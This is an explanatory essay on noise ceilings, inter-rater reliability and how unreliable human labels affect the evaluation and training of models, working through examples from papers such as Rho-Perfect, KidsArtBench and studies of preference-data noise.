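Researchers still confuse R with √R. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 language models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour, and compared the results with the average ratings of about 24 people per word. Their appendix defines the ceiling as the correlation between two independent panels of raters, and describes it as the highest correlation a noiseless model could be expected to reach. The ceiling averages 0.78 by that definition, but the main text gives 0.89, which is close to the square root of 0.78.

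The best model scored 0.76, which is 86% of the correct ceiling of 0.88. With a ceiling of 0.78, it would be at 97% and have almost no room to improve. The choice of ceiling matters much less in the paper's main experiments, where the models listed properties of abstract words, because no model scored above 0.37 and the panel-to-panel correlations were above 0.9.

In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has features such as "a chiseled jawline". Their appendix describes the upper bound on a model's correlation as ICC(1,k), the reliability of the average rating. The correct bound is the square root of ICC(1,k), which they give in the formula on the same page and use in their results.

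*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the reliability as the ceiling throughout. People rated how strongly various properties apply to a word. For words shown without a sentence around them, the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, so the ceiling was 0.92. The averaged scores of four language models had a correlation of 0.73 with the human averages, which is 80% of the ceiling. A ceiling of 0.84 would have given 87%.

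They describe 100% of the ceiling as human-level agreement, but a typical person would score much lower. A single rating had a reliability of 0.40 and the average of eight had a reliability of 0.84, so another person's ratings would correlate with that average at about √(0.40 × 0.84) = 0.58. The language models' ratings already had a higher correlation with the panel's average.

Neuroscientists often report the ceiling as a range instead. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, compared vision models with the brain activity of people looking at street scenes. For the lower end of the range, they correlated each participant's data with the mean of the other participants and averaged the results. For the upper end, they did the same but included the participant in the mean.

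For 12 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.25, these two values were 0.44 and 0.56 in an earlier table. A perfect predictor would correlate with one rater at √0.25 = 0.50, which lies between them. The lower value is too low because the mean of the other 11 raters still contains some error, and the upper value is too high because the mean includes the rater's own score. Tan and Deng sensibly measure their models against the lower one. This range applies to predicting one rater's scores, while the ceiling for predicting the mean of all 12 raters is 0.89.

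### A ceiling for uneven ratings

The ICC formulas assume that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters disagree equally about every item. Real datasets often break both assumptions. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling on a model's score without either assumption.

The proof defines a perfect predictor as the one with the smallest average squared error. For each item, this predictor outputs the average label that repeated panels would give. The difference between each label and its prediction is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the covariance between predictions and labels equals the variance of the predictions. The correlation is therefore the square root of the ratio of the predictions' variance to the labels' variance.

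We can't observe the perfect predictions, but their variance is the variance of the labels minus the average error variance. If an item has m ratings with a variance of s², the error variance of its mean is s²/m. This gives:

rho-Perfect = √(1 − average of s²/m over all items / variance of the labels)

Suppose the labels have a variance of 1. Half the items have four ratings each, with a rating variance of 1, so their error variance is 1/4 = 0.25. Raters disagree more on the other half, where the rating variance is 2, but those items have ten ratings each, so their error variance is 2/10 = 0.20. The average error variance is 0.225, so the ceiling on a model's score is √(1 − 0.225) = 0.88. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

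The best test of rho-Perfect would be to have two separate panels rate the same items, since its square should equal the correlation between the panels' ratings. Cumlin knew of no public dataset with such ratings, so he randomly split the raters in each of four datasets into halves. He calculated rho-Perfect from one half and compared its square with the correlation between the two halves' ratings.

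| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Square of rho-Perfect | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 4,974 | 8 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 1,349 | 5–583 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 20,100 | 17–146 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 60 | 6–100 | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The values match closely except for SOMOS, where the difference disappeared when he split each clip's ratings in half instead of splitting the raters. ICC(2,k) did much worse on MovieLens, where the number of ratings varies most, giving a reliability of 0.898 although the halves correlated at only 0.728.

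However, both halves come from the same pool of people, so the test can't detect errors that the whole pool shares. Cumlin also reports that the errors in the two halves had a covariance of zero to within 10⁻¹⁸. Even independent errors in real ratings would show a small covariance by chance, so this zero probably comes from how he calculated it and isn't evidence of independence. Wong and Paritosh's two rounds of word-similarity ratings would allow a more direct test.

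Cumlin then used the ceiling to examine DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. The test set had 2,500 clips with five ratings each. The last column below applies Spearman's correction.

| Clips | Program's r | Ceiling | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
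| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The program did worst on clips with bursty distortions, which also had the least reliable labels. If its corrected r on these clips had been 0.92, as it was overall, its observed r would have been 0.92 × 0.70 = 0.64. Unreliable labels therefore explain about half of the fall in observed r from 0.87 overall to 0.39 on these clips.

The other half may not be a special weakness with this kind of distortion. Spearman's correction removes the effect of the raters' errors but not of the program's, so if these clips are similar in quality, that narrow range would still lower the corrected r.

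### Streets that feel safe

Unreliable ratings don't always explain a model's low score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a route planner that favours streets where people feel safe. An AI model describes a street photograph, and a classifier uses the description to label the street as low, neutral or high risk.

To test these labels, participants in 70 sessions gave 3,669 ratings of 494 images from Huddersfield in northern England. They imagined standing at each location and rated, from 1 to 5, how safe they would feel. Two people who rated the same image differed by 1.17 points on average.

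| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the averages of two random halves of the raters | measured | 0.356 |
| Reliability of the full averages (Spearman-Brown) | 2 × 0.356 / 1.356 | 0.525 |
| Noise ceiling | √0.525 | 0.725 |
| Classifier's correlation with the averages | measured | 0.262 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.262 / 0.725 | 0.361 |

Parkinson and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.737 and a corrected correlation of 0.355. They estimate the reliability of a single rating at 0.138. With 7.4 ratings per image, the Spearman-Brown formula raises that to 0.542, and the square root of 0.542 is 0.736, which nearly matches their ceiling. Using the square root of 0.525 instead would give a ceiling of 0.725, a difference of no practical importance.

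The estimate of 0.138 is probably a little low because it uses the average of 7.4 ratings per image. That average includes 16 images that nearly everyone saw, with about 64 ratings each, while the others had about 5.5. Using the harmonic mean, which is about 5.7, gives a single-rating reliability of about 0.16.

Rater error therefore lowered the classifier's score from about 0.36 to 0.26. Most of the shortfall comes from the classifier, however, because even with error-free labels it would have accounted for only about 13% of the variance in how safe the streets feel. More ratings would raise the ceiling on the score to about 0.78 with ten per image and 0.87 with twenty.

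### Does human agreement limit a model's score?

A model can match human labels more often than humans match each other, for the same reason that its correlation with human ratings can exceed R.

Suppose two raters label items "yes" or "no", the true labels are evenly divided, and each rater independently gets 20% of them wrong. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always gives the true label agrees with either rater on 80% of items. If the label is instead the majority vote of three such raters, the same model agrees with it on about 90%.

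The argument applies even when there is no true answer. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time, because it never gives the less popular answer. Agreement between people is therefore usually lower than the highest score a model can reach. The two are equal only when people are unanimous or evenly divided on every item.

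In *GDPval*, pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader agreed with experts on 66%. The highest agreement with experts that any grader could reach depends on how the experts' disagreements were distributed. Assuming experts could choose only between two pieces of work, this ceiling is 71% if they were unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, and 82% if they split about 82 to 18 on every comparison. The grader was therefore between 5 and 16 points below the ceiling, and we can't tell where in that range from the agreement between pairs of experts alone.

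*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies this reasoning to programs that grade essays. Earlier studies of these programs often used agreement between two human graders as the ceiling. Uto calculates two targets instead. The first is √R, the limit for a perfect program. The second is √(single-rater reliability × R), the score expected from a program that makes errors as large as one human grader's.

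The table gives average quadratic kappas for two public collections of essays. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored separately for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, and ASAP contains essays on eight set topics. Each label is the mean or sum of two graders' scores.

| | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two graders | 0.501 | 0.754 |
| Expected for a program as accurate as one grader | 0.577 | 0.805 |
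| Ceiling for a perfect program | 0.816 | 0.926 |
| Standard program (BERT) | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| Stronger program (MTAA for ELLIPSE, NPCR for ASAP) | 0.685 | 0.817 |

On ELLIPSE, both programs score above 0.501, the agreement between graders, but even the stronger one is well below the ceiling of 0.816. Anyone who took 0.501 as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the task was finished or that something was wrong with the test. The stronger program's scores aren't strictly comparable with the ceilings, because its developers divided the essays into training and test sets differently.

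Uto also checked the ceiling with simulated essays whose true scores he knew. When the graders' errors were almost as large as the differences between essays, the graders' agreement was 0.482. The true scores agreed with the averaged grades at 0.797, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.806.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model's score can exceed the calculated ceiling if the formula's assumptions are wrong. In KidsArtBench, the set of children's artworks described earlier, two art teachers' scores for imagination correlated at only 0.22. The mean of two such scores has a reliability of 0.36, which puts the ceiling for a model's score at 0.60. But the model that Ye and colleagues trained on these artworks reached 0.65.

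The table compares the model's correlation with the ceiling for a mean of two teachers. Two new teachers rescored the 100 test drawings, and the last column shows the higher of their correlations.

| Attribute | Ceiling for a mean of two | Trained model | Better new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour richness | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Colour contrast | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Realism | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
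| Picture organisation | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Line texture | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Line combination | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Deformation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Transformation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Imagination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

One possible explanation is chance. A ceiling is an expected value, and 100 drawings are a small sample. A perfect predictor with an expected correlation of 0.60 would score between 0.46 and 0.72 in 95% of samples of that size, so 0.65 isn't surprising in itself. Wan and colleagues also warn that models may occasionally exceed a ceiling because of sampling noise.

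However, this explanation requires the model to be nearly perfect at judging imagination, deformation and transformation, even though it is far from perfect at judging colour. Chance also can't explain the new teacher's 0.89 for line combination, which is about six standard errors above the ceiling of 0.67.

A better explanation is that a senior expert set the final labels instead of averaging the two teachers' scores. If the labels for imagination were averages, each teacher's scores would correlate with them at 0.78, but the actual correlations are about 0.50. The average of both teachers' scores would correlate with the final labels at only about 0.63. The expert must therefore have changed many labels, and the ceiling depends on how reliable those decisions were. If the expert was very consistent, the ceiling could be well above 0.60.

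This would also explain how the model scored so well. It trained on hundreds of labels that the same expert had approved, so it could learn that expert's idea of imagination, including any part that other teachers don't share. If so, the model predicts this expert's labels well, but its score of 0.65 may overstate how well it would predict another panel's.

The square-root formula is a limit only if the model can't predict the errors in the labels. Suppose one severe teacher scores all the drawings from one school, and only that school uses yellow paper. A model could learn to give lower scores to drawings on yellow paper, and it would match the labels better than a perfect judge of the drawings.

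Errors that all raters share make the labels look more reliable than they are, so the calculated ceiling is too high for a model that predicts the true quality, as Uto points out. A model that has learned the shared error can still reach that ceiling.

### Comparing two models

Random error in the labels makes two models look more alike than they are. If their true correlations with an attribute are 0.80 and 0.70 and the labels have a reliability of 0.36, their expected scores are 0.48 and 0.42. The better model's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

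When there are only two possible labels, the observed gap in accuracy between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus twice the labels' error rate. If 20% of labels are wrong, a lead of ten points becomes a lead of six, and it takes nearly three times as many items to detect it with the same confidence. The ranking of the models is reliable only if the errors don't favour either of them. If raters prefer longer answers whatever their quality, the wordier model can score higher even if it is worse, however many items are rated.

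Parkinson and colleagues compared their classifier with a newer version that had done 44% better on an existing benchmark. On the Huddersfield images, the newer version scored 0.250, slightly below the original's 0.262. They suggest that a shared constraint outside the models may have limited both scores.

The noise ceiling doesn't support this, because both scores are only about a third of it. The two versions' predictions also correlated at only 0.155 with each other, so they must have picked up largely different information. If we put both sets of predictions on the same scale and averaged them, the result should correlate with the ratings at about 0.34, well above either version alone. A better model could therefore have scored much higher on these ratings. The training data is a more likely constraint, since both versions learned from the same 49 images.

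The comparison was also imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.13 against the newer version to 0.10 in its favor.

Many labels are unnecessary if the only question is which model is more accurate. If two models give the same answer to an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item can't affect which is more accurate. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) found that labels for the items on which models disagreed settled all 108 accuracy comparisons tested.

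Those labels settled none of the comparisons on a stricter measure, which also depends on the confidence each model assigns to its wrong answers, so two models with identical answers can still differ. Even someone who knew every label in advance and chose the most useful ones would have needed 56–57% of them on average.

Kuboyama treats the labels as correct. When they contain errors, it makes sense to collect extra ratings for items where the models disagree, because errors in the other labels don't affect which model is more accurate.

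### More items or more raters?

With a fixed number of ratings, it is usually better to rate more items once each than fewer items several times. Labels from single ratings are much less reliable, but averaging over many items also reduces rater error.

Suppose we want to know the average quality of a model's answers. The item variance is 1 and the error variance of one rating is 3, so single-rater reliability is 0.25. With 1,200 ratings from 1,200 different people, we could have 12 people rate each of 100 answers, or one person rate each of 1,200. The standard error of the average is:

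√((item variance + error variance / ratings per item) / number of items)

This is 0.11 for 100 answers and 0.06 for 1,200. Extra raters reduce only the error variance, while extra items reduce both parts.

The same applies to correlations. If Parkinson and colleagues had collected one rating for each of 3,669 images, their classifier's expected correlation would have been about 0.13, half of what they observed. But the standard error would have fallen from about 0.045 to 0.017, so the lower correlation would have been stronger evidence that the classifier works, at about eight standard errors above zero instead of six.

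New items aren't always free, however. Someone may have to find the photographs, or pay for a model to produce long reports. If adding an item costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per item for estimating an average is:

√(c × error variance / item variance)

In the example above, this is about two ratings per item if an item costs as much as one rating, and six if it costs as much as 12 ratings.

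*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) studies this trade-off for crowdsourced ratings of how well a written explanation describes what a neuron in an AI model responds to. Each rating of an image cost $0.004. Two raters per image gave the lowest error for most budgets, but one was enough when the method for combining the ratings started from another AI model's estimate.

If every item has only one rating, we can't calculate the noise ceiling. A practical compromise is to collect one rating for most items and several for a random subset. We can use the subset to estimate the reliability of a single rating, and the square root of that reliability is the noise ceiling for the items with one rating.

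The number of different raters also matters, even if each item has only one rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. The analysis required more raters when it tracked each rater's behaviour across items. For DICES, a set of safety ratings, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of error, and for a set of toxicity ratings it rose from 9 to 20.

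Suppose five people rate the answers of two chatbots, and they differ in how much they like the first one's chatty style. If this preference has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between people, it adds a standard error of 0.3/√5 = 0.13 to the difference between the chatbots' average scores. Having the same five people rate thousands more answers won't reduce that error, but dividing the existing work among 50 people would cut it to 0.04.

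## What a model can learn from unreliable labels

Rater error in a test set lowers a model's score without changing the model. Rater error in a training set could do more harm, because the model learns from it. Many researchers assume that a model can't be better than its labels. An early study of language processing, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, treated each annotator's accuracy as an upper bound for any system trained on that person's work. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators roughly limits how well a classifier can perform. The argument goes like this:

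1. Some of the labels are wrong.
2. A model learns to reproduce its labels.
3. It therefore reproduces their mistakes.
4. So the model is wrong at least as often as the labels are.

The first premise is true of almost any real dataset, but the second is only partly true. A model is given the item but not the circumstances in which someone labelled it, so it can only learn errors that are predictable from the item. Suppose a program learns to score cakes from photographs. If a judge gives one cake half a point too much because he is hungry, the program can't learn when to add half a point, because nothing in the photograph reveals his hunger. If he marks down every cake with coffee icing, the program will learn to do the same, because the icing is visible. The program therefore learns systematic errors, such as those due to a dislike of coffee, while random errors, such as those due to hunger,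 tend to cancel during training.

### Random error costs data

Developers often train a program to predict scores by minimising squared loss, the average squared gap between its predictions and the labels. For any given input, the prediction with the lowest squared loss is the average label. If each label is a true value plus an error, then:

average label for an input = average true value for that input + average error for that input

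When label errors are unrelated to the input and average zero, the best prediction is the same as with perfect labels. With enough data, a suitable model gets close to that prediction, however noisy the individual labels are.

Say the training photographs include 100 cakes that look nearly identical and all deserve a 5. If the label errors have a variance of 3, a single label is typically off by 1.7 points, the square root of 3. The average of the 100 labels is typically off by only 0.17. A program that learned this average would be about ten times as accurate as a single label.

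Yes/no labels work in a similar way. Let p be the share of items with a certain input that are truly "yes", and let e be the rate at which raters give the wrong label. The share of these items that raters label "yes" is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

As long as e is below 0.5, a true majority stays a majority, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The sampling error of a share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

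| Error rate (e) | How often two raters agree | Alpha | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.04 | 25 times |

The two middle columns assume that the true labels are evenly divided and that raters make mistakes independently. Alpha then equals (1 − 2e)², so the number of labels needed grows as 1/alpha. An alpha of 0.5 requires twice as many labels as perfect agreement would, and an alpha of 0.04 requires 25 times as many, which few projects could collect.

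Developers can also correct for random errors if they know the error rate, e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The corrected loss is (1 − e) times the loss for the label as given, minus e times the loss for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.5, the labels are random and contain nothing to learn, and the divisor is zero. The book puts most real error rates between 0.05 and 0.2, which means developers need between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many labels as they would without errors.

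This correction assumes that raters make both kinds of mistake equally often. If they miss 60% of true "yes" items and never label a true "no" item "yes", even the clearest "yes" items will have that label only 40% of the time. A model that picks the more common label will always answer "no". Its estimated probabilities would still rank the items correctly, so a developer who knew about the problem could fix it by lowering the threshold for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.2.

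Random errors also cancel only if the program averages over similar items, but a large network can memorise individual labels instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise mistakes in this way. A program that memorised the hungry judge's extra half point might add it to the score of a similar-looking cake.

### A model that outperforms its teachers

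Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to test the assumption that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to label higher numbers "yes". Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while a simple model trained on their labels averaged 0.35 with them. The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

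Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for answering "yes", made them more consistent, and let them use a second piece of information that the model didn't have. They also tried a model whose answers were as erratic as the annotators'. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions. In all eight exceptions it lacked the second piece of information, and in seven of them its answers were also erratic.

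In practice, information missing from a model's input seriously limits what it can learn, and more labels won't fix that. A program that reads only transcripts can't learn to recognise a sarcastic tone of voice, however carefully people have labelled the recordings.

### Systematic error is learned

With simulated data, researchers can compare a model's answers with the truth as well as with the labels. Reidsma and Carletta did this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) to test the common belief that labels with a kappa of 0.8 are safe to use.

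They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature that could take five values and one of five true labels. Each label applied to between 17% and 25% of the items. They varied how well the feature predicted the label, using eight levels. They then added mistakes to the true labels to imitate a human coder, which gave them 200 versions of the data with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 of the coder's labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the coder's labels and the true ones.

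When the coder made random mistakes, the network was more accurate against the true labels than against the coder's. It did not learn the mistakes, even at very low kappas, because they had no pattern. The usual test, which uses the coder's labels, therefore underestimated the network's accuracy by counting some of its correct answers as wrong.

When the coder overused the rarest label instead, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same fault, so the network scored better by repeating it, and its measured accuracy could exceed its true accuracy. With a feature that predicted the label very well, this overestimate occurred below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong feature, it occurred at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers tolerate, and with a weak feature it could occur even above 0.8.

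Such a high kappa can be misleading. Suppose the rarest label belongs to 17% of the items and each of the other four to about 21%, and the feature is useless for predicting the label. If a coder wrongly gives the rarest label to one in ten of the other items, it becomes the most common label, at 25%. The network will then always predict that label, scoring 25% against the coder's labels but only 17% against the truth. Two coders who independently overused the label at this rate would have a kappa of 0.81.

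*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's results for random mistakes. But their results for the overused label show that the bound can't hold for a model that has learned its raters' mistakes.

To look for patterns in disagreements, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's. If one coder often mistakes rhetorical questions for yes/no questions, the same pair of labels will keep recurring. Finding no relation doesn't prove that the labels are safe, partly because few items may have been labeled by both coders and partly because a test on disagreements can't find a mistake that both coders make. The test also needs adjusting, since coders who disagree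 can't have chosen the same label. If there are only two possible labels, the test is useless because one coder's choice on these items always determines the other's.

*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that programs classifying EEG brain recordings matched the labels of one dataset more closely than experts usually match each other. The paper suggests that the programs learned the judgment of the single team that labelled the dataset. They could also have averaged out the team's random errors, as the model did in Richie and colleagues' simulation. Testing the programs on a second team's labels would help to distinguish the two explanations, because programs that had copied the first team's habits would do worse on them.

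If one person labels every item, that person's habits become systematic errors that the model can learn. Randomly assigning the items to many people makes their individual habits mostly cancel, leaving only the shared ones. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against a reference set of labels, and a system trained on one person's labels scored close to that person's own level. By contrast, Pustu-Iren, Mühling and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance*, cite an earlier study in which programs trained on non-experts' labels outperformed those trained on experts' labels. They attribute this to a more varied group of annotators, which reduced individual bias.

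### Do models do worse where raters agree less?

Models can score lower on attributes that raters disagree about for three reasons. Unreliable labels may harm training, rater error in the test labels lowers the score of even a perfect model, and an item that gives raters little evidence gives the model little evidence too.

In *Learning to see people like people*, Song, Atalla and colleagues (2017) trained a program to predict people's impressions of 2,222 photographed faces. Fifteen people had rated each face on each of 40 attributes. Song and colleagues measured agreement by repeatedly splitting the raters of each face into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. Across the 40 attributes, this agreement had a correlation of 0.95 with the program's score, which seems to be strong evidence that a model's accuracy depends on agreement among raters.

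But much of the relation comes from the test labels. The table divides the program's score by the noise ceiling for an average of 15 ratings.

| Attribute | Correlation between groups of raters | Program's r | Noise ceiling | Program's r divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Trustworthy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Emotional | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
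| Uncommon | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed far less about "emotional" than about "happy", but after correcting for the ceiling, the program predicted "emotional" nearly as well. Across all 40 attributes, this correction lowers the correlation between the program's performance and rater agreement from 0.95 to about 0.70. The remaining correlation could come from noisier training labels or from faces that contain few clues to the attribute. For instance, whether a face looks "uncommon" depends on which faces the rater has seen before.

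Pustu-Iren and colleagues studied a program that finds 20 kinds of scene, such as "kindergarten" or "shipyard", in East German television recordings. They asked five archivists and five students to label 1,200 images. Across the kinds of scene, the program's accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with the archivists' alpha, 0.62 with the students' alpha and 0.78 with the number of training images. When the researchers predicted the program's accuracy on each kind of scene, the average error was 21 percentage points using the archivists' alpha alone, 20 using the number of training images alone and 14 using both. Agreement therefore seems to provide information that the number of images doesn't.

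The choice of images may explain part of this result. Most came from the program's own search results, so scenes it recognised badly had few true examples in the study. "Waiting line" had 10 and "panel building" had 66. Rare labels tend to have a lower alpha even when raters are just as careful, so the program's failures could have lowered the alphas.

*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between a language model's accuracy and the agreement between two annotators across 17 findings. The rank correlation was 0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.77. The model was 100% accurate on one finding where the annotators' kappa was only 0.39, and only 61% accurate on another where it was 0.94.

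This is weak evidence against a relation, because the interval also includes a strong relation. The finding with a kappa of 0.39 was present in only one of the 100 reports, so a single disagreement could have made a large difference. More importantly, Mouheb and colleagues used a ready-made model that hadn't learned from these labels, so their result can't show how unreliable labels affect training.

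In KidsArtBench, the set of children's drawings described earlier, the correlation between the two teachers' alpha and the trained model's r is 0.52 across the nine attributes. With so few attributes, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Ye and colleagues also tested the model before training it on the drawings, and the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, so the training labels can't be the main reason for it.

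The gains from training were, if anything, larger where the teachers agreed less. The model's r rose by 0.35 for line combination, where alpha was 0.29, and by 0.16 for colour richness, where alpha was 0.75. This suggests that a model can still learn when alpha between two teachers is low. It doesn't show that disagreement helps, because attributes with low initial scores had more room to improve and a senior expert had revised the labels.

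These studies show that agreement often predicts a model's score, but none shows how much noisy training labels harm the model. An experiment could measure this by varying the number of raters per item in the training set and testing every version of the model on the same reliable labels.

### Noise in preference data

Developers train language models on human preferences between answers, and people often disagree about which answer is better. *TaP* (2025) reports that its annotators agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with 60–75% in other work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools relabelled some carefully verified comparisons and matched the verified labels 76–81% of the time. If all disagreement were random and annotators chose between two evenly matched options, training with 60–75% agreement would need two to five times as many comparisons as training with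 perfect labels.

Some estimates of label noise are much higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share of noisy labels in four public preference datasets at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. Random errors at SHP's rate would make its 355,456 comparisons worth only about 700 error-free ones.

The real loss is probably smaller, because errors aren't spread evenly. The same paper points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If the labels are random for the ambiguous half of a dataset and have an error rate of 5% for the clear half, the dataset is about as informative as a set of perfect labels 40% its size. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, that figure would be only 20%.

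Theory and practice both suggest that models can learn from noisy preferences but do better with cleaner ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when their training data were verified and annotators followed clear guidelines. However, verification can remove minority opinions along with mistakes.

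The distinction matters because much of the disagreement may not be error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept every annotator's label. Quadratic kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, where three to five people did. Annotators had clearly conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons for the conflict in a sample of these pairs, and a pair could have more than one.

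| Possible reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but this may go too far. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so finding such a difference afterwards is weak evidence that it caused the disagreement. Nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again, which would have shown how many of their preferences were stable.

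Annotators' shared habits could do more lasting harm to a reward model than their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that annotators tend to favour longer answers. Length is easy for a reward model to detect, so it will learn this preference, and adding labels from similar people will only make it learn the preference more precisely.

Different groups of annotators may also have different habits. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the experts and online workers who labelled MultiPref, where two people from each group judged every pair of answers. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the pairs. There were 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the online workers did too, and the two groups preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of these. Six language models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. He warns that the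 matching rankings don't make the labels safe for training reward models, which learn from individual comparisons, though he didn't test this.

The 9.2% reversal rate is weaker evidence of a difference between experts and online workers than it seems. If everyone came from one population that split 82 to 18 on every pair, two random groups of two people would also make opposite choices about 9% of the time when both groups were unanimous. With larger groups, researchers could check whether experts differ more from online workers than from other experts. A reward model trained on plenty of data would learn only a consistent difference of this kind.

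### One label or several?

With a fixed number of ratings, labeling more items once each is usually better than labeling fewer items several times, for training as well as testing. Say raters give the wrong yes/no label 20% of the time and the developer can pay for 3,000 labels. One label on each of 3,000 items is worth about 1,080 perfect labels. With three labels on each of 1,000 items, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 10.4%, but the resulting 1,000 labels are worth only about 630 perfect ones.

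The same is true of scores because, as with test sets, extra raters reduce only the rater error. Several ratings per item make more sense if the model tends to memorise its labels or if new items are scarce. If a school has only 1,000 drawings, the developer can't buy more but can still pay for extra raters. Several ratings are also useful in the test set, where they show how people's opinions vary.

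### When the disagreement is opinion

Averaging is the right way to handle random error, but it can hide real differences of opinion. In an earlier example, ten people rated the politeness of a landlord's email, and half gave it a 1 or 2 while half gave it a 6 or 7. A model trained with squared loss would learn to predict 4, a score that nobody gave. Majority voting can also hide disagreement, since a six-to-four vote gives the same label as a unanimous one.

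Developers can preserve information about how raters disagreed by training on a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If seven of ten people call a comment offensive, its soft label is 0.7 instead of "offensive". Standard classifiers can do this without being redesigned. Under the usual log loss, training on all ten labels separately has the same effect as training on the soft label. Even one label per item is enough in principle, because the model can learn from many similar comments that about 70% of people find them offensive.

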